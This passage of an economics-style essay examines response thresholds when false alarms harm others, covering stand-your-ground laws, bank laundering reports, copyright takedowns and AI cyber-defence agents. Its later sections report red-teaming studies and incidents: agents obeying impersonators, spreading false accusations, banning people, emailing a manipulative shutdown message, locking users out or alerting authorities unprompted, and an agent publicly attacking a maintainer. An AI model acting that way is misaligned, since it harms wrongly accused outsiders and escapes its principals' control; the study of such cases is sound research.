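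The laws did not measurably reduce the crimes they might have deterred. Of 36 estimates for burglary, robbery and aggravated assault, none showed a statistically significant drop, and the preferred ones rule out a fall of more than 2.5%. If the laws had deterred many attackers, the benefit to other people, *e*, might have justified a lower threshold, but for these crimes *e* appears to be close to zero. Cheng and Hoekstra did not measure the benefit to people under real attack, who may have had fewer injuries or lower legal bills. A full accounting would include any such benefit in *B*.

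Later studies also found that homicides rose after states adopted stand-your-ground laws. McClellan and Tekin (2017) used monthly death records instead of police reports. They found about 30 additional homicides a month after a state adopted such a law, more firearm injuries, and no detectable fall in burglary, robbery or assault, according to Vital City's *Stand Your Ground Laws and Women's Safety*, written by one of the two economists. Degli Esposti and colleagues (2022) linked the laws to a rise of 8% to 11% in monthly homicide rates nationwide, according to Stateline's *Stand-your-ground laws linked to higher homicide rates, new report finds* (2025). Alabama, Florida, Georgia and Louisiana were among the states with increases of 10% or more. Because these studies largely examine the same wave of laws, their agreement is weaker confirmation than similar results from separate waves would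 be.

The final edition of a ten-year review series by RAND (2026), a US research organisation, covers 207 studies of gun laws. We Are The Mighty, a website for a military readership, reports that RAND now finds "supportive" evidence, its highest rating, that stand-your-ground laws are associated with more firearm homicides and more homicides overall. RAND had already given that rating to the link with firearm homicides in *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020). RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* describes the evidence on most individual gun policies as weak or inconsistent, and names stand-your-ground laws among the exceptions.

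#### Why the extra deaths are not a count of mistakes

The homicide figures do not record whether the dead person was a threat, so they do not show how many of the 600 additional deaths were false alarms.

Some of the deaths may be lawful killings that police reported as crimes. The FBI counts a killing by a private citizen as justifiable only if the dead person was committing a felony at the time. In an example from its handbook, two men argue over cards, one attacks with a broken bottle, and the other man shoots him dead and claims self-defence. The FBI does not count this killing as justifiable, although the shooter might be within his rights under the new laws.

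Cheng and Hoekstra estimated how many deaths such misreporting could explain. The 21 states reported 103 justifiable homicides in the year before their laws took effect. An older study suggests that police report only a fifth of lawful killings as such, which would put the true number at 515. The largest increase they found in comparisons within regions was about 70%, which would add 361 lawful killings, and police would record 289 of those as crimes. That is just under half of the 611 deaths in the 8% rise. But if police correctly report only a tenth of lawful killings, the same calculation gives about 650 misreported deaths, enough to explain the whole rise. Cheng and Hoekstra consider that unlikely but not impossible.

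The evidence on lawful killings is thin. RAND identified three studies of stand-your-ground laws and justifiable homicide, according to a passage quoted in TheGunMag, the magazine of the Second Amendment Foundation. Two had critical flaws in method, and the third, which was sounder, found uncertain effects.

Criminals may also have responded to the laws. A robber who expects armed victims has more reason to carry a gun and shoot first, and some of the additional people killed would then be victims. Cheng and Hoekstra found that killings connected with other felonies rose by about 20% in several of their estimates, but the increase disappeared when they allowed for a separate trend in each state. There was no clear increase in robbers' use of guns.

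A lawful killing can still be a false alarm, because self-defence law can excuse the reasonable but mistaken killing of a harmless person. Death counts also miss the many people who survive being shot by mistake. The laws clearly led to more killing without measurable deterrence. That fits a lower threshold, but we cannot tell from the studies how much of the increase came from acting on weaker evidence.

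### Banks that pay only for missed launderers

Banks start from almost the opposite position to armed defenders. A bank that moves a drug dealer's money usually loses nothing by it, so *B* is close to zero. Catching the dealer benefits the public, so *e* is large. When *B* is zero, the limit in the test for the direction of the gap is *b*, and a confidential report to the authorities does little harm to bystanders. A bank left to itself would therefore report too few customers.

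Governments correct this with fines. Since 1996, US banks have had to file a *suspicious activity report* on any transaction they consider suspicious with FinCEN, a Treasury agency that passes the reports to investigators. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, lists penalties for failing to file: $25 million for Riggs Bank, $24 million for Arab Bank and $50 million for AmSouth Bank. Banks paid nothing for reporting innocent people, who according to Takáts included Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

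#### How a large fine destroys information

Takáts shows that a large enough fine for failing to report money laundering makes a bank's reports useless. His model has one bank, one government and a transfer that may be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transfer, and if it does, it sees a warning sign that is right more often than not. It then decides whether to report the transfer. The government decides how hard to investigate, knowing only whether the bank filed a report. If it uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

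Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering, and the warning sign is right 90% of the time. It then appears in 90 laundering transfers and 90 legal ones, so a transfer with the sign has a 50% chance of being laundering. Of the 820 transfers without it, ten are laundering, or 1.2%.

The government wants to concentrate on likely launderers. Takáts assumes that the cost of an investigation rises with the square of its chance of finding the truth, so doubling the chance quadruples the cost. The government then does best when that chance is proportional to the probability of laundering. If we set the two equal for simplicity, the government uncovers the truth about half the time when the probability of laundering is 50%, and 1.2% of the time when it is 1.2%.

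Now take the bank's side. Filing a report costs it *c*. Not filing risks a fine *F*, but only if the transfer is laundering and the government finds out. If *q* is the probability of laundering and *I* is the government's chance of finding out about an unreported transfer, the bank reports when

*qIF* > *c*, or *q* > *c* / (*IF*).

The right-hand side is the bank's private threshold. With a filing cost of $100, a fine of $100,000 and *I* at 1.2%, it is about 8%. The bank reports transfers with the warning sign and does not report the rest, which is what the government wants. If the fine rises to $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.8%. Even transfers without the sign are now above it, so the bank reports every customer.

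The fine must also be large enough to make monitoring worthwhile. If monitoring a transfer costs $10, the arrangement works for fines between about $25,500 and $672,400.

| Fine | What the bank does | Reports per 1,000 transfers | Launderers caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | does not monitor | 0 | 10 |
| $25,500 to $672,400 | reports transfers with the warning sign | 180 | 45 |
| Above $672,400 | reports every transfer | 1,000 | 10 |

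With 1,000 reports, the government has the 90 useful ones it had before plus ten more. It catches fewer launderers because it cannot tell those 100 from the other 900. A reported transfer now has a 10% chance of being laundering, the same as one picked at random. The bank has also spent $110 on each transfer, so the outcome is worse than having no reports.

Part of the difference between 45 and ten arises because well-aimed reports make it worthwhile for the government to spend more on investigations. After investigation costs are subtracted, well-aimed reports still yield about four and a half times the benefit of useless ones.

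Takáts's model assumes no harm to innocent customers (*h* is zero), but excess reporting still does damage. Each unnecessary report makes every other report less informative, and the bank that files it bears almost none of that loss. Any harm to innocent customers would add to the damage.

#### Lower fines for worse crimes

The highest safe fine falls as laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm leads the government to investigate harder, so an unreported launderer is more likely to be discovered and the bank fears the same fine more. If the harm rose by half in the example, the limit would drop from $672,400 to about $448,000, and a fine of $600,000, which would have worked before, would now produce useless reports. Takáts argues that the larger fines that followed the 2001 Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, may have been a mistake of this kind.

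He recommends smaller fines and a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of filing and raise the highest safe fine to about $1.3 million. The fee matters most when monitoring is expensive. Without a fee, if monitoring costs more than $720 a transfer, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor also makes it report everyone. The bank pays the fee on correct reports as well as mistaken ones, but nobody has to rule on which were mistaken. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole without losing the incentive.

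#### Evidence from the United States and Italy

The early US figures fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions fell after peaking in 1999, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

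The figures cover one country over a few years, with no comparison group. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after 2001, and a report can be useful without leading to a money-laundering charge, for example by helping to solve another crime. FinCEN's complaint is more direct evidence that banks had lowered their thresholds, although FinCEN had its own reasons to dislike the growing number of reports.

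Evidence from Italy is more encouraging and comes from a stronger research design. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, used confidential data on the number and quality of banks' reports to compare banks before and after on-site inspections. Banks filed more reports after inspections, especially when the authorities then took some action. The increase was not confined to low-quality reports, contrary to what the crying-wolf argument would suggest.

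The Italian result may be consistent with Takáts's model, in which moderate pressure on banks produces more good reports and only heavier pressure ruins reporting. But the result does show that an increase in reports is, on its own, poor evidence of a lower threshold.

The model also assumes that the bank can only file a report or stay silent, but real reports describe what the bank saw. If investigators can search and rank those reports, weak ones do less to hide strong ones, and the sudden collapse above $672,400 becomes a gradual decline.

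A bank can also protect itself by closing the customer's account, an option the model leaves out. This hurts an innocent customer far more than a confidential report does. Suppose the fine is again $100,000 and the government has a 1.2% chance of finding out, so keeping a launderer costs the bank about $1,220 on average. If the account earns the bank $50, closing it saves money once the probability of laundering passes about 4%. If the account earns $1,000, the probability must pass 82%. On this arithmetic, fines for missing launderers lead banks to drop small customers on much weaker evidence than large ones, although an innocent person with little money may have the most to lose.

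### Copyright notices that cost almost nothing to send

Two parties make the decision in copyright enforcement. Under section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can send a notice to a service that hosts or links to an infringing copy. If the service promptly removes the material, it keeps a "safe harbour" from damages for its users' infringement.

If an infringing copy stays online, the copyright owner may lose sales. A service may lose its legal protection if it ignores a valid notice, but it loses at most an annoyed user if it obeys a mistaken one. Most of the harm from a mistaken notice therefore falls on the person whose lawful material is removed and on people who wanted to read or watch it. Karaganis and Urban explain that services can review notices on their merits, but how closely they do so depends on how much legal risk they will tolerate.

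Automation reduced the cost of sending a notice to almost nothing. If a notice costs one cent and removing a real infringement is worth a dollar, the owner gains from sending it whenever the probability of infringement is above 1%. If a person reads each page before sending a notice, that might take a dollar's worth of time, and the owner would need to be almost certain of infringement.

For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield interviewed and surveyed services and checked whether the claims in samples of takedown notices held up. They found "surprisingly high percentages of notices of questionable validity", with mistakes by both humans and automated systems. *The rise of the robo notice* (2015), an early account of the work, describes a sample of 1,800 requests from the 108 million that Google Search received over six months in 2013. At that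 volume, even a 1% error rate would mean more than a million mistaken requests.

The audit is dated, since it covers notices from 2013, mostly sent to a search engine, and some large services were already replacing notices with filters that check uploads automatically. "Questionable" is also a looser standard than "mistaken". Anyone can see that a notice names the wrong film, but it may take a court to decide whether a parody copies too much. Because the audit covers a single period, it cannot show that senders became less careful when software took over.

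#### Why a mistaken notice rarely costs the sender anything

Section 512(f) of US copyright law makes the sender of a takedown notice liable for damages and legal fees if it "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing. Because the misrepresentation must be knowing, a sender that makes an honest mistake is not liable, even if a few seconds of checking would have prevented it.

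The best-known case, *Lenz v. Universal Music*, concerned a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that copyright owners must consider whether a use is lawful "fair use" before they send a notice. But it ruled that a sender who honestly believes the use is unlawful is not liable, even if that belief is unreasonable.

This gives senders little reason to look closely, because a sender who finds that a notice is wrong would be liable for sending it. Software that compares only titles would not reveal the mistake, though a court might still punish deliberate blindness. In the warehouse example, section 512(f) adds to *c* only for false alarms that the sender knows are false. When a sender has a low threshold, most of its false alarms are notices it was unsure about.

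Small losses also discourage lawsuits. Someone who loses access to a home video for a few weeks has suffered little harm that a court can value in money, and a federal lawsuit is expensive. Similarly, in Shavell's example of a $100 accident, no victim sues, so nobody takes precautions.

Senders also have to swear to less than users do. A sender swears under penalty of perjury only that it is authorised to act for the copyright owner, while a user who wants the material back must swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake.

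#### Blocking a shared address

Italy's Piracy Shield, which began operating in 2024, uses a heavier response. Rights holders, mainly sports broadcasters, enter the internet addresses of suspected pirate streams into a system run by the communications regulator, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Unlike American seizures of internet domains, which a judge approves first, individual blocks need no prior court approval. The deadline is short because a football match is worth little to a broadcaster once it is over.

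A single numerical address can serve many unrelated websites, and blocking it cuts off all of them, even when the suspected stream really is illegal. The harm to those other sites and their users is the bystander harm *b*. In October 2024, the system blocked an address that Google Drive used, and people across Italy lost access to their own files. Greater certainty about the pirate stream would not prevent this harm, because the regulator would also have to check what else the address carries.

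### Telling a lower threshold from more responses

| Decision | Who pays for misses | Who pays for false alarms | Evidence on the threshold | Benefit to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting in self-defence | the defender | mostly the person shot | more killings, unknown share mistaken | no measurable deterrence |
| Reporting bank customers | the public, and banks through fines | customers and investigators | more US reports, fewer prosecutions | potentially large, if reports are well aimed |
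| Sending copyright notices | copyright owners, and services that ignore valid notices | people whose lawful material disappears | many doubtful notices, but no earlier period for comparison | small, since senders receive most of the gain |

The most informative evidence would be the success rate of the *additional* responses. In the example based on Takáts, half of the first 180 reports identify laundering. When the fine becomes too large, the bank files another 820 reports, and only ten of those identify laundering. If the bank had met more customers of the same kind, the success rate would have stayed at one half.

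By that standard, the US banking figures come closest to showing a lower threshold, because reports multiplied while prosecutions fell. The Italian inspections increased reports without the drop in quality that a much lower threshold would cause. The self-defence studies have the best evidence that a change in the law caused more responses, but they don't report a success rate. The copyright audit checked whether notices were valid, but not whether the share of valid notices had changed.

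The banking case is the only one with a large benefit to outsiders, and it also complicates the earlier finding that the warehouse company sends too few warnings. That calculation put the social threshold for a warning at 1.7% and assumed that recipients would take each warning equally seriously. About one warning in six is correct at the company's private threshold, but only one in 11 is correct at 1.7%. If recipients begin to ignore warnings because so few are correct, the benefit *e* shrinks and the social threshold rises. The company may still send too few warnings, but the shortfall would be smaller than the calculation suggested.

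## What changes when the decision is handed to an AI agent?

The law penalizes armed defenders and banks for some mistakes and not others. A principal that delegates the decision to an AI agent sets the penalties itself, through a reward or a set of instructions. Researchers who design agents to defend computer networks often publish these penalties, so anyone can check whose losses they include.

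### Whose losses the designs count

Two clear lists of penalties come from the CAGE challenges, public competitions in which entrants train agents to defend a simulated network. TTCP, a defence-research partnership of five English-speaking countries, runs the challenges. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) reproduces the penalties from the second challenge, and TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* gives those for the fourth, released in 2024.

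*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) works out how sensitive an intrusion detector should be, using a water network as its example. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) models a network under attack from ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) pairs a program that proposes responses with another that challenges them.

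| Design | Loss from a miss | Loss from a false alarm | Outsiders' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | "User breach" 0.1 a turn, "Server breach" 1, "Operational server impact" 10 | "Host restoration" 1, whether or not the machine was infected | none |
| CAGE 4 | "Red impact/access", 1 to 10 in most zones | "Local Work Fails", up to 10; "Access Service Fails", up to 5 | a contractor's, in the first phase only |
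| Ghafouri and colleagues | damage until the detector notices | the defender's cost of investigating | no separate term |
| Galinkin and colleagues | a fixed reward forgone | the cost of the defender's own actions | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | a "large positive reward" forgone | a penalty "proportional to operational disruption cost" | no separate term |

CAGE 4 comes closest to counting harm to an outsider. Its defenders protect a military base, and a contractor controls the base's drones from a separate network. In the first phase, the defenders lose 5 points for a failed connection or an attack in the contractor's network, more than for the same event anywhere else. Once either of two missions begins, both penalties drop to zero. According to *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024), the contractor's penalties should not affect training, because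 no defender can protect its machines. Failures in the zone labelled "Internet" carry no penalty in any phase, even though the challenge's stated priorities include keeping public services available.

CAGE 4 does penalize mistaken responses that harm the defender's own side. Simulated users work on every machine and occasionally set off false alerts. If a defender wipes and restores a user's machine, the user can't work for five time steps. In the zone that matters most to the current mission, each failed piece of work carries a penalty of 10, the same as a disruptive act by the attacker. One mistaken restoration there could therefore lead to a penalty of up to 50.

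Omitting outsiders is also less serious in a simulator than it would be on a shared server, because the CAGE defenders act on their own side's machines and can hurt few outsiders. It becomes a problem if someone reuses the same list of losses in a setting where responses affect other firms.

#### The thresholds inside the penalties

The cost-ratio rule can turn the CAGE 2 penalties into thresholds. Suppose an intruder would stay on a machine until the exercise ends, and restoring the machine removes it for good. With 50 turns left, an intruder on a user's machine would add a penalty of 50 × 0.1, or 5. Restoring the machine adds a penalty of 1 whether or not there is an intruder, so it is worthwhile when the probability of an intruder is above 1/5, or 20%. An intruder on a server would add a penalty of 50, so the threshold there is 2%.

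These thresholds depend on when the exercise stops. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) reports that the organisers scored entries over 30, 50 and 100 turns. The threshold for a user's machine is 33% at the start of the 30-turn exercise and 10% at the start of the 100-turn exercise.

Now suppose that restoring a server also interrupts a supplier's work, causing a loss of 4. With 50 turns left, the social threshold becomes 5/50, or 10%, which is five times the private threshold. Training on the published penalties would not teach a defender to use the higher threshold, because those penalties omit the supplier's loss.

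Trained defenders seem to respond on weak evidence when the penalty for responding is small. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) examined KEEP, one of two trained defenders that other researchers use as yardsticks. They found that CAGE 4 also deducts one point for every restoration, a penalty missing from its published reward tables. This penalty makes up 41.4% of KEEP's losses, or nearly 80 restorations in a 500-step exercise. By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6% of those restorations were correct, though other criteria give different figures. The penalty also doesn't track harm closely. If a defender orders a restoration while it is still busy with an earlier action, the simulator discards the order but still deducts the point.

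#### When an investigation becomes a response

Ghafouri and colleagues set the cost of a false alarm at *C*, the expense of sending someone to check. The defender's total loss is *C* times the expected number of false alarms, plus the damage an attack does before detection. The model ignores harm to outsiders, which is reasonable here because an investigation hardly affects them. But if the water company later lets the alarm close a valve automatically, a false alarm cuts off its customers, and *C* still covers only the company's own expense.

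Their main innovation would make that omission worse. They assume that an attacker strikes when it can do the most damage, such as when demand for water is high. A fixed threshold that makes the detector sensitive enough for those hours would cause needless alarms the rest of the time, so they make the detector more sensitive at critical times and less sensitive at others. That is correct if *C* is constant. But if the detector closes a valve automatically, a mistaken closure would also do the most harm when demand is high, so the best threshold might not change at all.

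Zhang and colleagues train their second program mainly to oppose unjustified responses. When the two programs disagree too much, a person makes the decision. On a public dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, their design mistook 1.8% of harmless cases for attacks, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier designs. It caught 96.1% of attacks, and 99.7% of its alarms were correct.

That last figure depends on how common attacks are. Together, the three figures imply that roughly six in seven test cases were attacks. On the shared server, only 200 of the 10,000 encounters are with hostile agents. The same detector would catch 192 of them and raise 176 false alarms, so about half of its alarms would be correct. A second program that looks for mistakes is probably still a good idea. The published design leaves the weights in its penalty for disruption to the deployer, who could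 include other firms' losses.

More detailed penalties may not help by themselves. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that rewards with many hand-tuned terms make training easier but can bias defenders towards riskier solutions.

### Giving an agent goals that are not the principal's own

A principal can also deliberately leave its real losses out of the agent's instructions. Vickers (1985) and Fershtman and Judd (1987) showed that a company's owner can earn more profit by telling the manager to pursue something other than profit.

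Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each unit costs 40 to make, and the price is 100 minus the firms' combined output. A manager who wants to maximize profit subtracts the unit cost and the rival's output from 100, then produces half the result. If both managers do this, each makes 20 units, the price is 60, and each firm earns 400.

Now the first owner offers a bonus for sales, so the manager acts as if a unit cost only 25 and makes 30 units. The rival anticipates this and cuts its output to 15. The price settles at 55, and the first owner earns 450. The manager has made more than the profit-maximising quantity given the rival's output, but the owner gains more from the rival's cut than it loses from the overproduction.

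The second owner can do the same. If each owner chooses the best bonus given the other's choice, each manager acts as if a unit cost 28 and makes 24 units. Each firm then earns 288, less than if neither owner had offered a bonus.

The advantage depends on the rival observing the manager's incentives and believing that the owner won't change them. If the rival doesn't know about the bonus and keeps making 20 units, the extra output pushes the price down to 50 and the first owner earns 300. Whether an owner should want a more or less aggressive manager also depends on how rivals react. Here, the rival cuts output when it faces an aggressive manager. When firms compete on price, a rival usually responds to a price cut by cutting its own price, so an owner does better with a manager who is less aggressive than one who simply maximizes profit.

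#### An agent that overstates the threat

The warehouse company might use the same strategy to deter attackers, telling its security agent that a miss costs 245 instead of 100, which lowers the threshold from 4.8% to 2%. If attackers notice and retreat, the company may gain. Baliga and colleagues similarly found that committing to a retaliation policy in advance reduces attacks.

In the 10,000 encounters with the original evidence, however, the change raises the company's own losses from about $9.4 million to $10.9 million. To recover the difference, it would have to scare off 96 of the 200 attackers. Attacking would become only about four percentage points riskier, which seems unlikely to deter nearly half of them. Other people's losses would rise from $52 million to about $110 million, but the company does not consider those losses in its decision.

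Letting attackers see the threshold also helps them evade it. In Galinkin and colleagues' model, the defender acts once its belief that an attacker is present reaches a threshold. An attacker that knows the threshold can calculate how much suspicion its next move will arouse. It spreads through the network until one more step might trigger a response, then locks the computers it already controls and collects a ransom. Galinkin and colleagues consider an attacker with little knowledge of the network more realistic, but an attacker that doesn't know the threshold can't be deterred by a change in it.

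An AI agent can also be a weak form of commitment, because a company can rewrite its instructions in minutes and attackers know that. Other people may be able to rewrite them too. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tried over two weeks to make six AI agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual computers, and they could edit the files that held their operating instructions.

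Other defenders may react differently from attackers. The delivery firm's security agent might see a neighbour that is quick to cut others off as a threat and cut it off in return, much as one firm's price cut can provoke another's. If so, the warehouse company would do better with an agent that is slower to treat others as hostile than the company itself would be. This would move its threshold towards the social one, but only as far as the risk of retaliation justifies.

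### One setting, many encounters

A software company that sells one security agent to a thousand customers may set a single default threshold for all of them, whereas a security firm's thousand human guards each apply a slightly different one. If each customer has 10,000 encounters a year like those on the shared server, the private threshold produces about 723,000 false alarms a year across all customers, and the social threshold about 21,000. The company could remove most of that difference by changing the default in one update.

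Spreading the cost over many companies can also make better evidence affordable. The improved detector was too expensive for a single warehouse company at 20,000, but a vendor could spend 20,000 developing it, sell it to three such companies for 7,000 each, and make a profit.

#### The same mistake everywhere

Copies of one agent can repeat the same false accusation. Suppose the delivery firm serves 20 warehouses, each with a security agent that uses the private threshold. Each agent has a 7.4% chance of wrongly disabling the firm's account, so the firm loses about 1.5 of its 20 accounts on average.

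If the security agents err independently, the chance of losing more than half of the accounts is about three in 100 million. If they all run the same model and see the same evidence, they may all err together, in which case the firm has a 92.6% chance of losing nothing and a 7.4% chance of losing every account. The average loss is the same in both cases, but a delivery firm can survive the loss of one or two customers more easily than the loss of all of them.

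Suppose losing most of its accounts bankrupts the firm, at an extra cost of 5,000. When false alarms come in batches of 20, this adds 250 to the harm from each, raising *h* from 60 to 310. The social threshold for disabling the account rises from 45% to 325/415, or 78%. Each warehouse's private threshold stays at 4.8%, and no warehouse sees more than one false alarm. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem of failures that emerge from interactions between organisations' agents and that no single organisation's controls can reach.

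Repeated accusations can also look like stronger evidence than they are. In the running example, an agent that one warehouse has disabled has about a 16% chance of being hostile. If a second warehouse disables it on independent evidence, the chance rises to 65%, and a third raises it to 95%. If all three run the same model on the same evidence, the second and third accusations add nothing, so the chance stays at 16%. Someone who counts accusations without checking whether they are independent could bar an agent that is probably harmless.

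In a small example from Shapira and colleagues, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly refused to believe the email. However, they checked by asking the chat account whether it was genuine, and an impostor controlling the account would have given the same answer they accepted. They also treated their agreement with each other as confirmation.

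Sharing a model doesn't guarantee the same decision, though. Doug and Mira both ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but when another researcher asked each of them to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later discussed the requests in a shared chat channel, Doug called his "social engineering" (an attempt to trick someone into giving access), and Mira then stopped accepting such requests from that researcher. These two agents came to agree by talking, so agents at different companies may make correlated accusations even if they run on different models, provided they share their suspicions.

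### Agents that accuse

Doug's warning took little effort and was arguably correct, since the researcher was testing the agents' defences. Other agents in the study acted on accusations that had no basis.

One researcher impersonated the owner of an agent called Ash and falsely told it that a named man was trying to harm the owner and many others. The researcher told Ash to spread the news as widely as possible. Ash emailed its whole mailing list and other people, and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post failed only because of an unrelated suspension. Within minutes, recipients were asking about the email.

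In another test, a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules kept in a document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added a list of banned members and their alleged offences, and Ash removed people from the chat server on request. The document also included a "Security Test Day", on which Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to make it shut down, which would have counted as a strike if it had worked.

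In these cases, Ash mostly failed to weigh weak evidence at all, rather than giving it too much weight. Shapira and colleagues argue that current agents have no explicit model of whom they serve and who else their actions might affect, and tend to satisfy whoever is most insistent. Such an agent can harm outsiders even when its principal wants it to be careful.

We can't estimate how often this happens from the study, because it collected single cases under deliberate attack. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Agents also refused some similar requests. One declined to publish a fake emergency broadcast to other agents, even after the researcher hid the instructions in code and then in an image.

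#### Unprompted reports to the authorities

Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tested behaviour, describes scenarios in which the model discovered serious wrongdoing by its users. When the model had command-line access and was told to take initiative, it often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that such action could be mistaken if the model saw incomplete or misleading information.

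The software developer Theo Browne soon afterwards published SnitchBench, which compares how readily different models do this. Each model reads invented internal documents in which a drug company conceals safety problems in a clinical trial. The test varies the tools available and how boldly the instructions tell the model to act, then counts how often the model contacts the government or the press.

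The company is guilty every time, so the test measures readiness to report but can't detect false alarms. A model that reported every company would get the same score as one that reported only guilty companies. To tell them apart, a tester would need matching files from an innocent company, with the same alarming emails and a harmless explanation further down.

A real incident in February 2026 did have a human target. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting software matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent, which then published a blog post attacking him by name. Shambaugh bore the damage to his reputation, and whoever ran the agent had little reason to take it into account. The incident shows that an agent can make a public accusation outside a laboratory, but we can't estimate from one case how often this happens. Rejecting a contribution is also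 not much like an attack, so the case may be better evidence of how agents retaliate than of how they judge threats.

#### The missing comparison

None of these designs or tests compares a defender trained on its principal's losses with one trained on everyone's, so they can't confirm that a trained agent's threshold would move by the calculated amount, or even in the right direction.

CAGE 4 would be a reasonable place to measure the gap between the private and socially optimal thresholds. A researcher could add outside firms to the simulated network, train one group of defenders with those firms' losses set to zero and another with the losses counted in full, and give both groups the same ambiguous alerts. The difference between the probabilities of hostility at which the two groups respond would be a direct measure of the gap.

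Comparing private and social defenders requires training more than one of each. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch three times with a repaired version of its own recipe, changing only the random starting point, the average scores ranged from about −317 to −190. A difference that large between a single private defender and a single social one could easily be luck.

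## Would making defenders pay for wrongful strikes close the gap?

A company may leave an outsider's loss out of its security agent's reward because it never pays for that loss. If the outsider could sue and win, the company would bear the loss and have a selfish reason to train a more cautious agent. Scholars have studied this remedy most closely for *hacking back*, in which the victim of a computer attack strikes at the attacker's machine.

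### A model of hacking back

Kesan and Majuca's *Hacking Back*, a working paper later published as *Optimal Hackback* (2010), is the closest formal treatment. It models a game between a hacker and a firm, in which innocent third parties make no moves but can be harmed. The hacker decides whether to attack. The firm then sues, hits back, or just repairs the damage. To sue or hit back, the firm must pay to trace the attack.

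The hacker gains from an attack but risks a police fine, a court award to the firm, or damage to the hacker's machine. A firm that strikes back prevents part of its loss if it has traced the right machine. If it has traced the wrong one, it prevents nothing and harms a third party, whom it must compensate in the main version of the model.

Let *q* be the chance of hitting the hacker, *M* the damage the firm prevents by doing so, and *T* the damage to a third party if it misses. Ignoring the cost of tracing, hitting back pays when *qM* > (1 − *q*)*T*, or

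*q* > *T* / (*T* + *M*).

This is the cost-ratio rule again, with damages to third parties replacing the firm's own cost of a false alarm. If *M* is $80,000 and *T* is $20,000, the firm should hit back only when it is more than 20% sure of its target. Without liability, the firm ignores *T* and its threshold is zero.

The cost of tracing also matters, because the firm pays it whether or not an attack has happened. If the firm traces attacks correctly four times in five, hitting back is worth 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 20, or 60, on average for each real attack. If tracing costs 6, it is worthwhile only when at least one suspected attack in ten is real.

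Hitting back can also deter attacks. Suppose a hacker gains 50 from an attack, expects a fine of 30, and would lose 100 if the firm hit the right machine. If the firm hits back a quarter of the time, with the same 80% accuracy, the hacker also expects to lose 20 from retaliation, which cancels the gain left after the fine.

The model leaves out a common kind of false alarm. In the model, a third party is harmed only when the firm traces a real attack to the wrong machine. If there was no attack, the firm pays for the tracing and nobody is harmed. On the shared server, however, the typical wrongly targeted agent made odd requests that were never an attack.

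#### Should the attacker's losses count?

Kesan and Majuca compare the firm with a social planner who adds up everyone's gains and losses. They find that the firm hits back too readily because it ignores harm to third parties unless it is liable, and ignores harm to the hacker even if it is. If the hacker loses 40 from a successful strike, the planner's threshold is 20/(20 + 80 − 40), or 33%, compared with 20% for a firm that compensates third parties.

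It is debatable whether the second omission is a mistake. The planner also counts the hacker's gain from hacking as a benefit to society, which few people would accept. A hacker can avoid being hit by not attacking, and the risk of loss discourages attacks. But allowing unlimited damage to attackers would let victims impose punishments that normally require a trial, and the attacking machine often belongs to someone else.

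A reasonable compromise is to ignore the attacker's losses that are needed to stop an attack and count any beyond that. Kesan and Majuca's proposed rule has much the same effect, since it limits firms to the force necessary to protect their own systems. In the warehouse example, counting a loss of 30 to the attacker would raise the social threshold for disabling the account from 45% to 75/135, or 56%.

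#### Permission with conditions

Kesan and Majuca conclude that allowing firms to hit back generally makes society better off. Where the police already deter hackers, or hitting back isn't worth the trouble, allowing it changes nothing. Elsewhere it reduces total losses, provided in some cases that the expected harm from hacking exceeds the hacker's gain.

In their comparison, however, the planner chooses when to hit back, so a selfish firm with the same permission might not produce the same gain. They therefore propose allowing a firm to hit back only if police and courts are ineffective, the damage prevented exceeds the potential harm to innocent parties, and the firm has a good chance of hitting the hacker. The firm would also have to use good detection and tracing technology, keep its force proportionate, and compensate third parties.

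In the model, the planner never sues the hacker, because doing so would only add legal fees. But third parties also need lawyers to collect compensation from the firm, and the model omits that cost.

### Attacks routed through innocent machines

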